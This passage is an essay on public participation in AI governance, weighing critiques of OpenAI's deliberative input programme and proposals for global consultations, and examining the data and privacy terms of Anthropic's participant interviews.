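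The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a roundtable where six participants met OpenAI after an earlier consultation on AI risks. They worried that people who relied too much on AI would lose the ability to think critically, and they asked for clearer information about how the systems work. The organisers recommended that companies test for overreliance and create forums for public input. The participants could explain their concerns in person, which few survey respondents can do, but the company still decided what to do about them.

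In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 people and analysed ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They found that the buttons encourage quick individual complaints about performance and discourage discussion among users. Group deliberation would help with this, but they argue that deliberating about a model's rules won't fundamentally change the balance of power between the public and the company. They want companies to discuss the models' purpose with the public.

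### How far the replies go

Moats and Ganguly acknowledge that the programme was only a pilot, as OpenAI had said from the start. This is a good answer to the complaint that the 2023 results had no force, but it works less well for later exercises, such as the one in August 2025, in which OpenAI again decided which proposals to accept. Moats and Ganguly also object that calling something a pilot can postpone discussion of what the final procedure should look like.

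OpenAI acknowledged several of the limits, such as what is lost when people don't meet in person. Acknowledging them suggests that the company wasn't hiding the programme's weaknesses, but it doesn't fix them.

Another charge is that companies use public participation to avoid regulation. OpenAI cited a paper on this danger in its call. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* reports that OpenAI also described its efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation. Despite that stated intent, a company could still point to its consultations when arguing against a particular law. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that big technology companies funded many projects of this kind, and that showing AI can improve democratic decisions helps to counter criticism that it undermines them. This is a good reason for other funders to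 support some of the research, although it doesn't make the results wrong.

The teams that Moats and Ganguly contacted agreed that OpenAI didn't try to steer their work after funding them, so the company is unlikely to have shaped the findings directly. But its funding call had already influenced the projects, and one team reported that OpenAI preferred results in the form of principles.

Many of the teams also felt that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected it already had a plan. OpenAI let the teams work freely, but that doesn't show it cared about the results, since a company that didn't care would have little reason to interfere. Innovation Origins quotes an e-mail in which OpenAI told the Deliberation at Scale team that it was impressed by what they had built and invited them to discuss further collaboration. OpenAI was praising the tool and the team's ideas,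 not the 226 statements people had agreed on. It had said openly that it cared more about methods than answers, so it broke no promise to the teams, but participants who thought they were helping to set ChatGPT's rules could reasonably feel disappointed.

The critique is weakest on scale, because some projects involved large numbers of people in small discussions. Deliberation at Scale did this through video calls, and Ron Eglash of the Ubuntu-AI team proposes a "fractal" arrangement in which local discussions feed into larger ones. Moats and Ganguly welcome both. Neither arrangement gives participants more power over the company that receives the results.

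Companies may soon have an even larger role in running consultations. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, because no government or broadcaster can reach as many people. The author would prefer a citizens' assembly combined with local referendums, but thinks there may not be enough time. If the companies also wrote the questions and summarised the answers, they would control most of a process meant to give the public a say over them. An independent body could do both jobs and use the platforms only to invite people.

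### What happens to participants' answers

Anthropic says that before people agree to an interview, it tells them how it plans to use their responses. It also says the findings help shape how it builds Claude. It shares the findings with policymakers and independent researchers, but none of this commits the company to a particular change.

For interviews completed on or after 23 March 2026, the main terms published by Anthropic are:

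| Subject | What the terms allow |
|---|---|
| Collection | Anthropic keeps the answers, account data and details such as the time of the session |
| Linking | It may combine answers with aggregated summaries of how the person uses Claude, and compare one person's answers across studies |
| Publication | It may publish answers without identifying details, subject to choices the participant makes during the session |
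| Sharing | It may give study data to selected outside researchers or journalists, subject to the same choices |
| Access | Staff who need the data for their work can see it, and the Trust and Safety team may review sessions flagged under Anthropic's usage rules |

Removing a name doesn't always make an interview anonymous. A midwife in a small town who mentions her job, her divorce and her son's illness could be easy for a neighbour to recognise. Interviews are more useful than surveys because they collect this kind of detail, but it also makes them harder to publish safely. When participants agree to an interview, they may not know how much they will reveal, because they can't see the follow-up questions in advance. It would help to show them the transcript at the end and let them remove passages before they decide whether Anthropic may share it.

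The possibility of a safety review could also affect what people say. Somebody who thinks Claude is too restrictive may want to describe a request it refused. If the request came close to breaking the usage rules, describing it could get the interview flagged, so a cautious participant might leave it out. Anthropic has good reason to look into threats of violence, even those made in an interview, but it could tell participants before they start whether describing a refused request can lead to action against their account.
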